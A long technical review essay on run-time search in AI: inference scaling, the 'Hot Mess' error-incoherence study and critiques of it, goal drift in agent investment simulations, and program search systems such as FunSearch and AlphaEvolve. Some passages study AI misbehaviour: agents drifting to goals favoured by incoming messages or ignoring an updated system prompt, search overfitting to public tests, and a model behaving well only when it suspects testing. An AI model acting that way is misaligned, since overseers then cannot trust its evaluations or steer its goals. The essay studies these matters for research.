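In OpenAI's plot for o1, accuracy on AIME rose linearly with the logarithm of run-time computation, according to *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety*, an essay from January 2025. If each doubling of computation adds 5 points, for example, going from 50 to 70 per cent takes 16 times the computation. The line has to flatten before it reaches 100 per cent, and the slope for o1 may not hold for later models or other tasks.

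Repeated sampling can flatten sooner. Chen and colleagues give pass@*k* for their base model on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems:

| Attempts per problem | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| 1 | 28.5% |
| 4 | 47.5% |
| 16 | 61.4% |
| 64 | 71.0% |
| 256 | 78.5% |

The first fourfold increase adds 19 points and the last adds 7.5, even with a perfect evaluator to pick out the right answer.

Longer traces don't always help either. In *Search, Fail, Recover*, models generally scored lower on small Sudoku puzzles when they wrote out their reasoning. Comparisons between long and short traces can also mislead, because harder problems tend to lead to longer traces. Changing the length limit on the same problems is a fairer test. DeepSeek did something close to this when it doubled R1-Zero's limit to 65,536 tokens late in training. Accuracy and length both jumped, though the weights were still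 changing.

Cost limits how much run-time search is practical. At its most expensive setting, o3 cost about $3,000 per task on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. In a comment on the January 2025 essay, the writer Gwern argued that run-time search gives an immediate boost but soon levels off, and that improving the search further then requires a better model. Developers can train that model partly on the search's successful traces, with the dead ends removed, much as AlphaGo Zero was trained on the results of its own search.

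## Whether longer runs pursue a steady target

A longer run gives a model more chances both to make mistakes and to correct them. When a long run fails, the model may have worked steadily towards the wrong result, or it may have acted without any consistent aim. Only the first kind of failure looks like optimization for an unintended target, which is what worried Hubinger and colleagues. A single run isn't enough to tell which happened, but repeated runs of the same task are, because a model with a steady wrong target should keep failing in the same way.

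In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) measured how consistent models' errors are across repeated runs. They concluded that errors become less consistent as models reason and act for longer, so failures of future systems may look more like industrial accidents than the pursuit of a wrong goal.

### Bias and variance in a model's errors

The study splits a model's error into two parts:

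error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, and variance is how widely its answers scatter around that average. Hägele and colleagues kept the weights fixed, whereas statisticians usually measure variance by training a model several times. The scatter therefore came from random sampling and, in some tests, from different worked examples in the prompt. Their measure, error-incoherence, is variance divided by total error. It is 0 if the model always fails in the same way, and close to 1 if almost all its error is scatter.

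For coding tasks, each software test was scored 1 if the model's code passed and 0 if it failed. Suppose a task has four tests, and two agents each fail a quarter of them on average. One agent always fails the fourth test and passes the rest. The other fails each test at random in a quarter of its runs, so its average score on each test is 0.75. For each test, this second agent's bias² is 0.25² = 0.0625 and its variance is 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875.

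| Agent | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always fails the same test | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Fails each test at random | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0.1875 | 0.75 |

Running the second agent again will often fix a failure, but running the first again never will.

An agent can have a high error-incoherence score and still be reliable. If the second agent failed each test in only 1 per cent of runs, its error would fall from 0.25 to 0.01, but its error-incoherence would rise from 0.75 to 0.99. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a critical response, makes the same objection, that a model with tiny variance and even tinier bias would score as highly incoherent even though it could be extremely good at achieving its aim.

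The critique also objects to the name, because people normally use "incoherent" for muddled behaviour in general. One of the paper's authors agreed that the word had caused confusion and suggested the more precise "cross-sample error-consistency". The conference abstract calls the measure "incoherence", while the revised paper uses "error-incoherence".

### Longer reasoning and less consistent errors

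Hägele and colleagues tested three of the leading reasoning models of summer 2025, Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini, along with the open Qwen3 family. The tasks included GPQA, the general-knowledge test MMLU, and SWE-bench, in which agents fix reported problems in real software projects. The researchers also asked safety questions, such as whether a model would accept changes to its training objectives. They collected at least 30 samples per question. On GPQA and MMLU, they took three samples with each of 10 different sets of worked examples. On SWE-bench, they ran each model 30 times on each of the 500 tasks.

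Error-incoherence was higher on questions that a model reasoned about for longer on average, and on coding tasks where agents took more actions. Difficulty could be part of the reason, since models reason for longer about hard questions.

To separate length from difficulty, the researchers split each question's samples at the median length. Accuracy was similar in the two halves, but error-incoherence was substantially higher in the longer half. The same was true of coding runs with more actions. This is the study's best evidence, because neither the difficulty of the question nor a difference in accuracy can explain much of the gap. But it does not prove that length causes the incoherence, because a model that makes an unlucky early mistake may both reason for longer and end up with an unusual answer.

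On one safety question about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 switched between two answers on almost every sample. The researchers chose this example because its variance was among the highest, but it shows that a single answer to such a question can be poor evidence of a settled preference.

### Larger models and a flaw in the measure

The results for model size were mixed. As Qwen3 models grew to 32 billion weights, their error-incoherence fell on easy MMLU questions but rose on the hardest, although Hägele and colleagues describe the rise as noisy. Error-incoherence on the hardest questions also rose with size in Google's Gemma 3 models, but not in Meta's Llama 3 models. According to the critique, Gemma's error-incoherence on MMLU fell with size in four of the five groups of questions.

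There is a more serious problem with the way the measure treats right answers. Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, ran the original code on invented sets of nine answers to a question with three options:

| Right answers | First wrong option | Second wrong option | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 1.000 |
| 1 | 8 | 0 | 0.125 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 0.940 |

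A model that is right eight times out of nine scores as more incoherent than one that answers at random. The main version of the measure uses logarithms of probabilities, and when the most common answer is right, it counts almost all the error as variance. The agent that failed only 1 per cent of the time showed a similar problem with the version based on squared errors.

Over a set of questions, the measure roughly equals the number of answers that differ from the model's usual answer, divided by the number of wrong answers. Suppose a small model gives 200 wrong answers, of which 50 are slips on questions it usually gets right and 150 are on questions it gets wrong every time. Its score is 50/200, or 0.25. A larger model might make 30 slips and give 10 consistently wrong answers. Its score is 30/40, or 0.75, even though it departs from its usual answer less often than the small model.

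Graham and colleagues then applied four other measures to the original data, such as how often two sampled answers to the same question disagree. On the hardest fifth of MMLU, all four fell from the smallest to the largest model in each of the three families, and the same happened on GPQA. This is strong evidence against the idea that larger models answer hard questions less consistently. It does little to weaken the comparison of long and short samples, because accuracy was similar in both halves.

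They also tested 16 models from OpenAI and Anthropic, including the 2026 models GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5. Each model answered 175 short questions 20 times, and another language model grouped the answers into incompatible positions. The questions had clear-cut answers or high stakes, so that ambiguity or indifference would be unlikely to explain a change of answer. Depending on the model, all 20 answers took the same position on 71 to 94 per cent of the questions.

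Models that the researchers had trained further on narrow data were much less consistent. One, trained to write insecure code, gave five incompatible descriptions of itself when asked who it was. In one pair of such models, mixing ordinary examples into the training data restored consistency. These results suggest that consistency depends heavily on training. However, the experiment was not a repeat of the study by Hägele and colleagues, since the questions were short, the models had no tools, and the researchers turned off reasoning in most models that had it.

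### Reasoning budgets and averaging

Developers can set a reasoning budget, which controls how much a model reasons before it answers. On GPQA, larger budgets raised accuracy and slightly lowered error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. This need not contradict the finding about long samples, because a larger budget lets every run reason for longer, whereas a run that is unusually long for its budget may already have gone wrong. Hägele and colleagues suspected that larger budgets improve backtracking and error correction. However, when they counted how often Qwen3 wrote "wait" in its reasoning, they found no clear relation to error-incoherence on GPQA, and on MMLU more frequent use of the word went with higher error-incoherence.

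Averaging has a much clearer effect. The researchers drew 320 answers from o4-mini for each GPQA question, each giving a probability for every option, and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, while bias stayed the same. If bias² and variance each make up half the error to begin with, averaging four answers reduces variance's share to 20 per cent, and averaging 32 reduces it to 3 per cent.

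A system can be consistent even if its individual runs are not. A program that averages many answers could be very steady, but it could also steadily repeat a mistake that most of the answers share. An agent that acts in the world has fewer chances to average, because it can't undo some actions, such as sending an email. It can still average or choose among plans before acting, and a coding agent can work on separate copies of a project.

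### Networks trained to imitate an optimizer

Language models have no single target that researchers can measure exactly, so Hägele and colleagues also trained small transformers on a task that does. The target was the lowest point of the function

*f*(*x*) = ½(*x* − *b*)ᵀ*A*(*x* − *b*).

Here *x* is a position with four coordinates, *b* is the lowest point, and the matrix *A* determines how steeply the function rises in each direction. The chosen matrix made the function curve 50 times as sharply in one direction as in another, like a long, narrow valley. A hand-written optimizer started from random points around *b* and repeatedly moved 0.005 units in the direction of steepest descent. It produced 20,000 paths of 4,096 steps each, or about 80 million examples of a position and the next step.

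The transformers had between about 47,000 and 5 million weights. They received each position as a string of digits and signs and learned to predict the next step in the same format. All the training positions came from the optimizer's paths. During testing, ordinary software added the network's predicted step to the current position and fed the new position back to the network, repeating this 2,048 times. A small error could therefore lead to a position unlike those in training, where the next prediction might be worse.

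Larger networks followed the optimizer's path for longer and ended closer to the lowest point. Bias was the distance from the average end point to *b*, and variance was the scatter of the end points, both adjusted for the shape of the valley. Both fell as the networks grew, but bias fell much faster. Error-incoherence also rose during a run, though in the smaller networks it levelled off once they stopped following the path and stalled. Hägele and colleagues concluded that larger networks learn the right target faster than they learn to pursue it consistently.

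The experiment supports this conclusion only weakly. Each network always chose its top-ranked token, so it took the same path every time it started from the same point. The variance came from comparing 4,096 different starting points, whereas the language-model tests compared repeated attempts at the same question. A network's end points can therefore add to the variance even if the network is perfectly predictable, always stalling in the same place from a given start.

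Low bias is also poor evidence that a network has learned the target. If the starting points lie evenly around *b*, the end points of a network that never moves will average to *b*. Its bias is then zero and all of its error counts as variance, although it has learned nothing about where to go.

The critique raises a different objection, that the smaller networks lacked ability rather than having a different goal. All the networks were trained on the same target, so the experiment could show how imitation errors change with size, but not whether a capable network would start to pursue its own target.

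Hägele and colleagues compare the task to training a mesa-optimizer, but a network could succeed without being one in Hubinger and colleagues' sense. The function *f* stayed the same throughout, so the network only had to learn which step to take from each position. This is amortised optimization, which doesn't require the network to represent *f* or compare possible steps. The network and its loop together are a better candidate for an optimizer under Flint's definition, since a well-trained network should move back towards *b* after a disturbance.

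### Dynamical systems that must learn to optimize

A language model in a loop is a dynamical system, meaning that its state, here the context, changes over time according to a rule. Hägele and colleagues argue that such a system does not optimize by default, because almost none of the possible dynamical systems optimize a fixed objective. Developers therefore have to train a model both to act as an optimizer and to pursue the right goal, and it is an open question which is harder.

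According to the critique, the rarity argument would apply equally to systems that write grammatical English, which are just as rare, yet language models write it very well. Developers do not choose systems at random, and they work hard to make models complete long tasks. One of the paper's authors replied that this was the point, since every useful property takes work. The reply is a reasonable defence of the claim that optimization requires training, but it gives no reason to think a model will learn the right goal before it becomes good at pursuing goals.

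The argument about accumulating errors is stronger. Suppose each step of a run adds a random deviation with a variance of 1. After 1,000 steps, the variance is 1,000, and the run is typically about 32 units off course. If the agent instead detects its deviation and removes a tenth of it at every step, the variance levels off at 1 / (1 − 0.9²), or about 5.3, and the run stays within a few units of its course however long it lasts.

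This is control in Demski's sense, and it shows how a system with noisy steps can still pursue a steady target. If the target is wrong, the same correction reliably leads the agent to the wrong outcome. A commenter on the critique noted that an effective optimizer may also have good reason to be unpredictable. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, the best strategy against a skilled opponent is to choose at random.

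Agents can correct themselves by following a plan and checking the result before they finish. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that a final check may find a problem only after much wasted effort, and that each action can look plausible on its own even when the run is drifting. It proposes training a second agent to detect and correct drift during the run.

Hägele and colleagues' tasks also had clear targets, such as a right answer or a set of tests. They acknowledge that if developers train a model on a badly chosen objective, bias from that objective could come to dominate as the model improves. They therefore take their results as a reason to worry relatively more about reward hacking. They also give an example of a harmful accident, in which an AI means to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry.

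The critique adds that the paper assumes models don't hide their goals. One of the authors replied that a deceptive model would fail consistently, so its failures would show up as bias. This is true only if the model pursues its hidden goal during the test. A model that behaves well whenever it suspects it is being tested could have as little measured bias as an honest one.

### Goal drift in long agent runs

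Most of these experiments compared final answers or test results, so they do not show whether an agent's goal changes during a run, which researchers call goal drift. In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) measured goal drift in a simulated investment firm. They told an agent either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. Over 30 trading quarters, the agent received news and emails that favoured the other goal, but no direct order to switch.

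The drift score compares the agent's investments with those it makes without this pressure. If the agent normally puts 80 per cent of its budget into shares that suit its goal, but only 60 per cent under pressure, the score is 0.2. With a plain instruction to maximise profits, the four models scored between 0.51 and 0.93. A more forceful instruction reduced drift considerably. The best agent, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting. The drift was consistently towards the goal that the messages favoured, rather than random.

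In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on newer models. Every model except the older GPT-4o-mini kept to its goal over 30 steps with only minor fluctuations. The researchers then had the newer models take over from GPT-4o-mini after it had drifted, with its messages still in the context. Several of them drifted too, and only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently across versions of this test. Some models identified the right goal and invested new money accordingly, but did not sell the unsuitable shares they had inherited.

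In another test, the researchers changed the goal in the system prompt after 15 steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing the old goal, while the version of Sonnet that reasons first usually switched to the new one. Holding steady is a fault here, because the agent's history outweighs its current instructions.

Long runs can break down even without deliberate pressure. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, reports that capable models made a profit in most runs of Vending-Bench, a simulated vending-machine business whose runs can last for more than 20 million tokens. But every model fell into a "meltdown" loop in some runs and rarely recovered. These breakdowns had no clear connection with a full context window. They resemble the erratic failures described by Hägele and colleagues more than they resemble a gradual change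 of goal.

The most recent evidence comes from *3D GameDev Arena* (Bai, Jian and colleagues, 2026), in which agents built browser games from scratch. The runs took hours and about 1,000 model calls on average, and the software compacted the context several times. For three of the models, a language model reviewed a sample of actions from each quarter of a run. It judged whether each action served the task (goal retention) and whether it followed the agent's original plan (plan adherence). The table gives the results for the largest games.

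| Model | Goal retention, first quarter | Goal retention, last quarter | Plan adherence, last quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 100% | 100% | 91.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 84.5% | 96.2% | 98.6% |

None of the three agents drifted from the goal late in a run. GPT-6.1 Sol departed from its plan towards the end, but mostly to do work that still served the game, such as adding features approved after it wrote the plan. In many of its lapses, Kimi K3 broke working rules, for example by starting to code when told only to plan. The agents did not face the conflicting messages used in the investment test, so this is evidence that they keep to a goal in ordinary work, but not that they resist pressure.

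A steady goal did not guarantee a good game. Kimi K3 and GPT-6 Astra did about equally well in automatic tests of their games' code, but people strongly preferred Astra's games in blind comparisons. Bai and colleagues attribute much of the difference to how the agents checked their work. Kimi K3 spent most of its debugging on checks that never displayed the game, while Astra mostly built the whole game and tested it. Both agents corrected their errors, but the feedback Astra received was closer to what players would experience.

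## Program search with a language model as the source of variations

Program search keeps many versions of a program, whereas the game-building agents each revised a single project for hours. The search runs each version to get a score and, unlike best-of-*n* sampling, asks a language model to write new versions based on earlier ones that scored well.

Two systems from Google DeepMind made the method well known. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) introduced FunSearch, and *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) described its successor. In both systems, the language models' weights stay fixed throughout the search.

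### How the loop works

The user supplies an evaluator, which runs a candidate program and returns a score, and a first program, which can be trivial. FunSearch then repeats five steps:

1. It picks two programs from its store, favouring high scores and short code.
2. It builds a prompt with the worse program labelled version 0, the better one version 1, and an empty version 2 at the end.
3. The language model writes the body of version 2.
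4. The evaluator runs the new program on a set of test inputs.
5. FunSearch discards the program if it crashes, takes too long or gives invalid output. Otherwise the program goes into the store with its scores.

To pick a program, FunSearch first groups programs that have identical scores on every test input. It then chooses a group with probability proportional to *e*^(*s*/*T*), where *s* is the group's score and *T* is a setting called the temperature. A group that scores 11 is 2.7 times as likely to be chosen as one that scores 10 at a temperature of 1, and about 55 times as likely at 0.25. The temperature falls as programs accumulate, then jumps back up, so the search alternates between exploring widely and concentrating on the highest-scoring groups. Soft best-of-*n* uses the same kind of rule to pick its final answer.

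A search that always builds on its best program can get stuck on one that no small change improves. FunSearch therefore splits its stored programs into separate populations, called islands. Every four hours it empties the half of the islands whose best programs score lowest, and restarts each with the best program from a surviving island.

AlphaEvolve runs a similar loop on larger pieces of code. FunSearch changes one function of up to 20 lines and needs about a million samples from a fairly small model. AlphaEvolve can edit hundreds of lines across a whole file and needs only thousands of samples from the stronger Gemini 2.0 models. Its prompts can also include test results, equations and research papers.

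This kind of program search is selection in Demski's sense, but earlier scores affect which candidates it tries next, as they do in AlphaGo Zero's tree search. Engineers wrote the loop, and users choose the scoring function.

*Scattered Forest Search* (2024) treats code writing in general as optimization over the space of possible programs. This is black-box optimization, because the optimizer can get a score for a program but cannot calculate which change would raise it. ∇-Reasoner could get that information from its reward model's gradient, but program search relies on the language model's knowledge of code to find promising changes. *Scattered Forest Search* also prompts the model for varied programs so that the search covers more of the space. Its 2024 benchmark gains are too old to indicate how much the technique would help current models.

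### From a standard packing rule to a better one

In online bin packing, items of different sizes arrive one at a time, and a program must put each into a bin immediately while using as few bins as possible. A common rule, best fit, puts each item in the fullest bin that still has room for it. Romera-Paredes and colleagues gave FunSearch best fit as its first program.

Suppose an item of size 30 arrives, and two open bins have 38 and 70 units free. Best fit puts the item in the first bin and leaves a gap of 8, which may never be filled. Several of the rules FunSearch found would use that bin only if the fit were very tight, for example if it had 31 units free. Otherwise they usually put the item in a bin with more room, which here leaves a more useful gap of 40.

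The table gives the percentage of bins used beyond a theoretical minimum. FunSearch evolved separate rules for the standard test sets and for the simulated workloads.

| Test problems | Best fit | Evolved rule |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest standard set | 5.81% | 5.30% |
| Largest standard set | 4.94% | 2.47% |
| Simulated workload, 5,000 items | 3.98% | 0.68% |
| Simulated workload, 100,000 items | 3.79% | 0.03% |

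During the search, the evaluator scored the rule for the standard sets only on problems the size of those in the smallest set, yet the rule's lead over best fit grew on larger problems. On the largest simulated workload, best fit used 3.79% more bins than the minimum, while the evolved rule used 0.03% more. The finished rule is ordinary code and runs without a language model.

AlphaEvolve later found a rule for a related problem, assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres. Novikov and colleagues report that the rule recovers an average of 0.7 per cent of the company's computing capacity. AlphaEvolve also sped up part of the code that trains Gemini, which cut total training time by 1 per cent. Run-time search with one fixed model thus shortened the training of later ones.

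Every FunSearch run beat the baseline on bin packing, but success on some other problems depended more on luck. When the task was to find a large set of points in an eight-dimensional grid with no three in a line, only 4 of 140 runs found the record set of 512 points.

### What each part of the loop contributes

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The previous best general method, which Volker Strassen published in 1969, needs 49. AlphaEvolve started from a standard numerical search that used gradient descent to turn random numbers into a valid multiplication method. Over 15 rounds of changes, the language models added random noise to help the search explore, a penalty for numbers far from an integer or half-integer, and other refinements.

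The evaluator scored each program by how few multiplications its discovered methods used and how often it found them from different random starts. AlphaEvolve was therefore searching for a better optimizer, and each program ran its own optimization during scoring. Both searches ran in ordinary code outside the language models.

Novikov and colleagues removed or restricted parts of AlphaEvolve one at a time. In one test they removed the evolving store, so every prompt contained the same initial program. In others they left out background material, used only a small model, or allowed changes to only one function. Each change made matrix multiplication results clearly worse for the same amount of computation. Removing the store or the background material also worsened results on a second problem, finding how many equal spheres can touch a central one. The published curves combine several targets,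 so they don't show how many multiplications each part saved.

Romera-Paredes and colleagues found that FunSearch's results did not depend much on the choice of model, as long as it had trained on enough code. They saw the model mainly as a source of varied, valid programs with an occasional interesting idea. FunSearch could probably work with weak proposals because it drew so many of them.

### Comparisons with repeated sampling

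The test without a store comes close to repeated sampling, but AlphaEvolve's developers ran it on their own system and tasks. An independent comparison, *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026), was less favourable to elaborate loops. It compared ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve, with two simpler methods on nine mathematical problems from the AlphaEvolve paper. Each method had a budget of $20 per problem. The first simple method, independent sampling, is best-of-*n* with the evaluator's score. The second, sequential sampling, puts earlier programs in the prompt, but picks them at random from those that ran successfully, regardless of score.

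Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems, and sequential sampling did so on six. Favouring high-scoring programs during the search therefore added little at this budget. The evidence is limited, because the researchers could afford only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem. On the sphere problem, all three methods fell far short of AlphaEvolve, which found an arrangement of 593 spheres; the three methods reached at most 438. AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget, so the comparison doesn't show how much a loop gains during a long search.

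How people set up the problem had a larger effect. With expert hints in the prompt, ShinkaEvolve reached a known circle-packing result in all three runs, but with a minimal prompt it did so in only one. On another problem, every method lowered a bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. When the researchers rewrote the problem to allow a wider class of functions, every method reached 0.3482, an improvement about 20 times as large. According to Gideoni and colleagues, *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), which applied AlphaEvolve to 67 problems, also found that a good formulation could decide whether the search succeeded.

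In *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026) compared methods by giving each one 25,600 samples from the same model. OpenEvolve, an open version of AlphaEvolve, did better than independent sampling on two mathematical problems and worse on a third. The comparison was somewhat unfair to OpenEvolve, because its long prompts often left too little room for the model to finish its answer.

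A store of earlier solutions helped much more on a task of writing fast code for graphics chips. The best program from independent sampling took 5,352 microseconds to run. When the model could start from earlier solutions, with its weights still fixed, the best time fell to 2,061 microseconds. Code can get faster through many small changes, which favours building on earlier versions. In the mathematical tasks, a single program can run a long numerical search, which may explain why independent sampling does so well there.

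The result of a comparison can also depend on which resource is held equal across methods. Gideoni and colleagues compared methods at equal dollar cost on the mathematical problems, and Yuksekgonul and colleagues used equal numbers of samples, while *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (2026) argues for equal numbers of tokens. *Compute Allocation for Self-Evolving LLMs* (2026) fixed the budget at 512 model calls and found that dividing it among several runs, with more calls for the promising ones, gave the best or nearly the best results.

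### Where the search effort goes

*What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu et al., 2026) reports on 121 runs of four program-search systems, of 100 rounds each. In a typical run, about 30 per cent of the lines the model added were identical to lines it had deleted earlier in the same line of descent. The best program was usually only four to six generations from the first, so most of the effort went into branches that contributed nothing to it.

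The most common change was to numerical settings, such as a step size. The researchers took 15 programs from the middle of mathematical runs and tuned their settings with a conventional optimizer, using 24 evaluations each. In 13 cases, the tuned program matched or beat the best program from the whole run. A short run of a conventional optimizer could therefore often have replaced the later rounds, at least on the mathematical tasks.

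Pelleriti and colleagues also took 36 moments when a run had found a new best program and reran the prompt from each one ten times. The model almost never wrote the same program again, but the new programs typically reached 76 per cent of the original score. This is some evidence that the system is optimizing in Flint's sense, since it can approach a high score by different routes. However, the test repeated only one step of each run.

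Programs that scored well during the search did not always score well on new tests. In programming contests, the systems optimized scores on public test cases, and the researchers then evaluated the programs on hidden ones. Two of the four systems overfitted on at least 30 per cent of the problems. On one problem, ShinkaEvolve raised its public score while its rating on the hidden tests fell by 1,610 points.

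### Proofs and records in 2026

Program search needs scores that rank failed attempts, but the proof checker Lean only accepts or rejects a proof. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, AlphaProof Nexus, that gets such scores by having language models compare unfinished proofs for plausibility, clarity and novelty. It turns these judgements into Elo ratings and uses a formula like AlphaGo Zero's to choose which proofs to develop. The system solved 9 of 353 open problems from a catalogue based on the work of the mathematician Paul Erdős, including two that had been open for 56 years, for a few hundred dollars per problem.

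The researchers then gave the nine solved problems to a simpler system with no shared store. It ran separate agents, each of which revised its own proof using Lean's error messages and notes from earlier attempts. This system also solved all nine, but cost more on the hardest. The store therefore made the search cheaper but wasn't necessary for any of these proofs. The researchers didn't test the simpler system on problems that the full one missed, so the comparison can't show whether it would have solved any of them.

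The ratings were also an imperfect guide. Among the highest-rated failures, many proofs depended on an unproved step that restated the theorem, and others relied on published results that did not exist. As with AlphaProof, Lean's final check kept these mistakes from producing false theorems, but they still wasted effort.

A very simple loop can also set records. *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (2026) reports ten new records on Packomania, a website that lists the best known packings, at a total cost of $28. The loop is a single script that calls the language model once per round and keeps only the best candidate so far instead of a population.

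In *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026), AlphaEvolve searched for new tree-search algorithms for playing games. In three of four groups of tests, with 1,000 simulations per move, the evolved algorithms won about 65 to 72 per cent of comparisons with PUCT, the selection rule used in AlphaZero, and in the fourth they were about even with it.

Some of the year's major AI results in mathematics are not evidence for program search. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) credits OpenAI's internal Astra model with ten results on longstanding problems, but it does so when describing a move towards more autonomous systems.

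### Training on the problem being solved

Yuksekgonul and colleagues combined a store of solutions with changes to the weights. Their method, TTT-Discover, starts with an open model from OpenAI and spends about $500 on a single problem. It repeats the following steps 50 times:

1. It picks eight earlier solutions, using a version of AlphaGo Zero's formula that looks at the best result reached from each one instead of the average.
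2. The model writes 64 new attempts from each, or 512 in all.
3. The evaluator scores the attempts, and the program adds the results to the store.
4. Reinforcement learning adjusts a small set of weights added to the model, so that the next attempts are more likely to resemble the most successful ones.

Ordinary reinforcement learning trains a model to raise its average reward, but here only the best solution matters. TTT-Discover therefore weights each attempt by *e*^(β*R*), where *R* is its reward and β controls how strongly training favours high rewards. Take three attempts with rewards of 0, 1 and 2. Subtracting the average reward gives advantages of −1, 0 and +1, so the middle attempt has no effect. With β set to 2, dividing each weight by the average weight and then subtracting 1 gives advantages of about −0.95, −0.65 and +1.60. Training now makes the middle attempt less likely and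 concentrates on the best one.

On an Erdős problem about overlapping sets of numbers, AlphaEvolve lowered the best known upper bound from 0.380927 to 0.380924, and TTT-Discover then lowered it to 0.380876. Independent sampling from the OpenAI model that TTT-Discover used reached 0.380906 without a store of earlier attempts or further training. That is more than a third of TTT-Discover's improvement over AlphaEvolve.

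On the graphics-chip task, training without a store of earlier solutions reached 5,274 microseconds, barely faster than the 5,352 from independent sampling. The store without training reached 2,061, and the two together reached 1,203, faster than the best human entry at 1,371. These figures come from one run of each version, but the differences are large. Training seems to have helped mainly when the model had good earlier solutions to start from.

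Like AlphaProof, TTT-Discover uses test-time reinforcement learning, which removes the usual separation between training and use. The user receives a solution instead of a new model. Yuksekgonul and colleagues point out that the model's average performance can be poor as long as it finds one exceptional solution. The method trains a network, as in amortised optimization, but does so to solve one present problem, as in direct optimization.

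The weights of such a system therefore do not stay fixed at run time. Safety tests done before the run also apply less directly, because they were done on different weights. The method penalises large departures from the original model's behaviour, which limits this problem but does not guarantee that the earlier results still hold.

A system can also train one model while leaving another fixed. In *Evolving in Thought Space* (2026), a small model trains on the problem and proposes high-level changes, while a much larger model with fixed weights writes the full solutions. This avoids training the larger model, but its solutions can still change because the smaller model gives it different guidance.

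## Agents that keep written lessons between tasks

AlphaEvolve and TTT-Discover build up a store of solutions to one problem. An agent can instead carry text from one task to the next. After it acts and receives feedback, it writes a lesson about what worked or failed and saves it in a file or database. When a similar task comes up, the agent or its scaffold finds the relevant lessons and adds them to the context. These lessons may change how the agent handles later tasks, even though its weights stay fixed.

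### How a store of lessons changes behaviour

Most current designs derive from two 2023 systems, *Reflexion* and *Voyager*. *Reflexion* turns a score or a pass-or-fail result into a short written summary, which the agent reads before its next attempt. Over 12 rounds, this raised success on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, by 22 percentage points. The agent in *Voyager* plays the video game Minecraft and saves working programs instead of advice. It could reuse these programs in a new world for unfamiliar tasks.

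Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Memento-Skills*, call this deployment-time learning, to distinguish it from pre-training and fine-tuning, which both change the weights. They write the behaviour of an agent with a store *M* as

π(*a* | *s*, *M*) = Σ μ(*c* | *s*, *M*) · *p*(*a* | *s*, *c*), summed over the items *c* in *M*.

Here *s* is the situation, *a* is an action, μ is the probability that the agent retrieves item *c*, and *p* is the probability that the fixed model takes the action after reading that item. Suppose the store holds only a lesson about password resets, and the model handles refund requests correctly 20 per cent of the time after reading it. The agent then adds a lesson about refunds, and the model handles refund requests correctly 90 per cent of the time after reading that one. If the agent retrieves the refund lesson four times out of five and the password lesson otherwise,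 the overall success rate is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 76 per cent. The improvement comes entirely from the change in which lessons the agent retrieves, since the model responds to each lesson as it did before.

Like amortised optimization, the store uses work on one task to make later ones easier, but it keeps the results in text rather than in weights. Users of OpenAI's Codex can do something similar by hand with saved standing instructions. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (2026) describes altk-evolve, an open-source library that does this automatically, using a language model to extract lessons from an agent's past runs and merge near-duplicates. In one test, 147 runs produced 290 lessons, which the library merged into 191. Of these, 144 each came from only one original lesson, so most of the store would help only if a rather specific situation came up again.

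### Learning from verdicts and corrections

Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026), in *Learning on the Job*, tested such a store on 97 customer-service tasks from the banking section of a benchmark called τ-bench. Another language model plays a customer with a hidden goal. The agent can search about 700 policy documents and change records in a database, and it succeeds if the database ends up in the right state. Each agent went through all 97 tasks four times, under one of three conditions:

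- With no memory, it could search the policy documents but kept nothing between attempts.
- With verdicts, it learned after each conversation only whether the outcome was right. After a failure, it could record what to avoid but not guess at the right answer.
- With corrections, it also received the right sequence of actions after each failure.

The agent wrote its main lesson from each conversation as a rule that named a situation and the action to take or avoid. In another test, each model read the store that the other had built from corrections, without adding to it. The table gives the average success rate over all four rounds.

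| Condition | Mistral Large | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 6.4% | 24.8% |
| Verdicts | 10.3% | Not tested |
| Corrections | 17.0% | 39.7% |
| The other model's store | 28.9% | 31.4% |

For Mistral Large, verdicts raised the success rate to 1.6 times the baseline and corrections raised it to 2.6 times. The gain from verdicts is less certain, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.8 to 7.2 percentage points. The averages understate the later effect of corrections because they include the first round, when the agent had no lessons about the current task. In the fourth round, Mistral Large solved 23 tasks with corrections and 7 without memory. With corrections, Sonnet 5 solved 26 tasks in the first round and 48 in the fourth.

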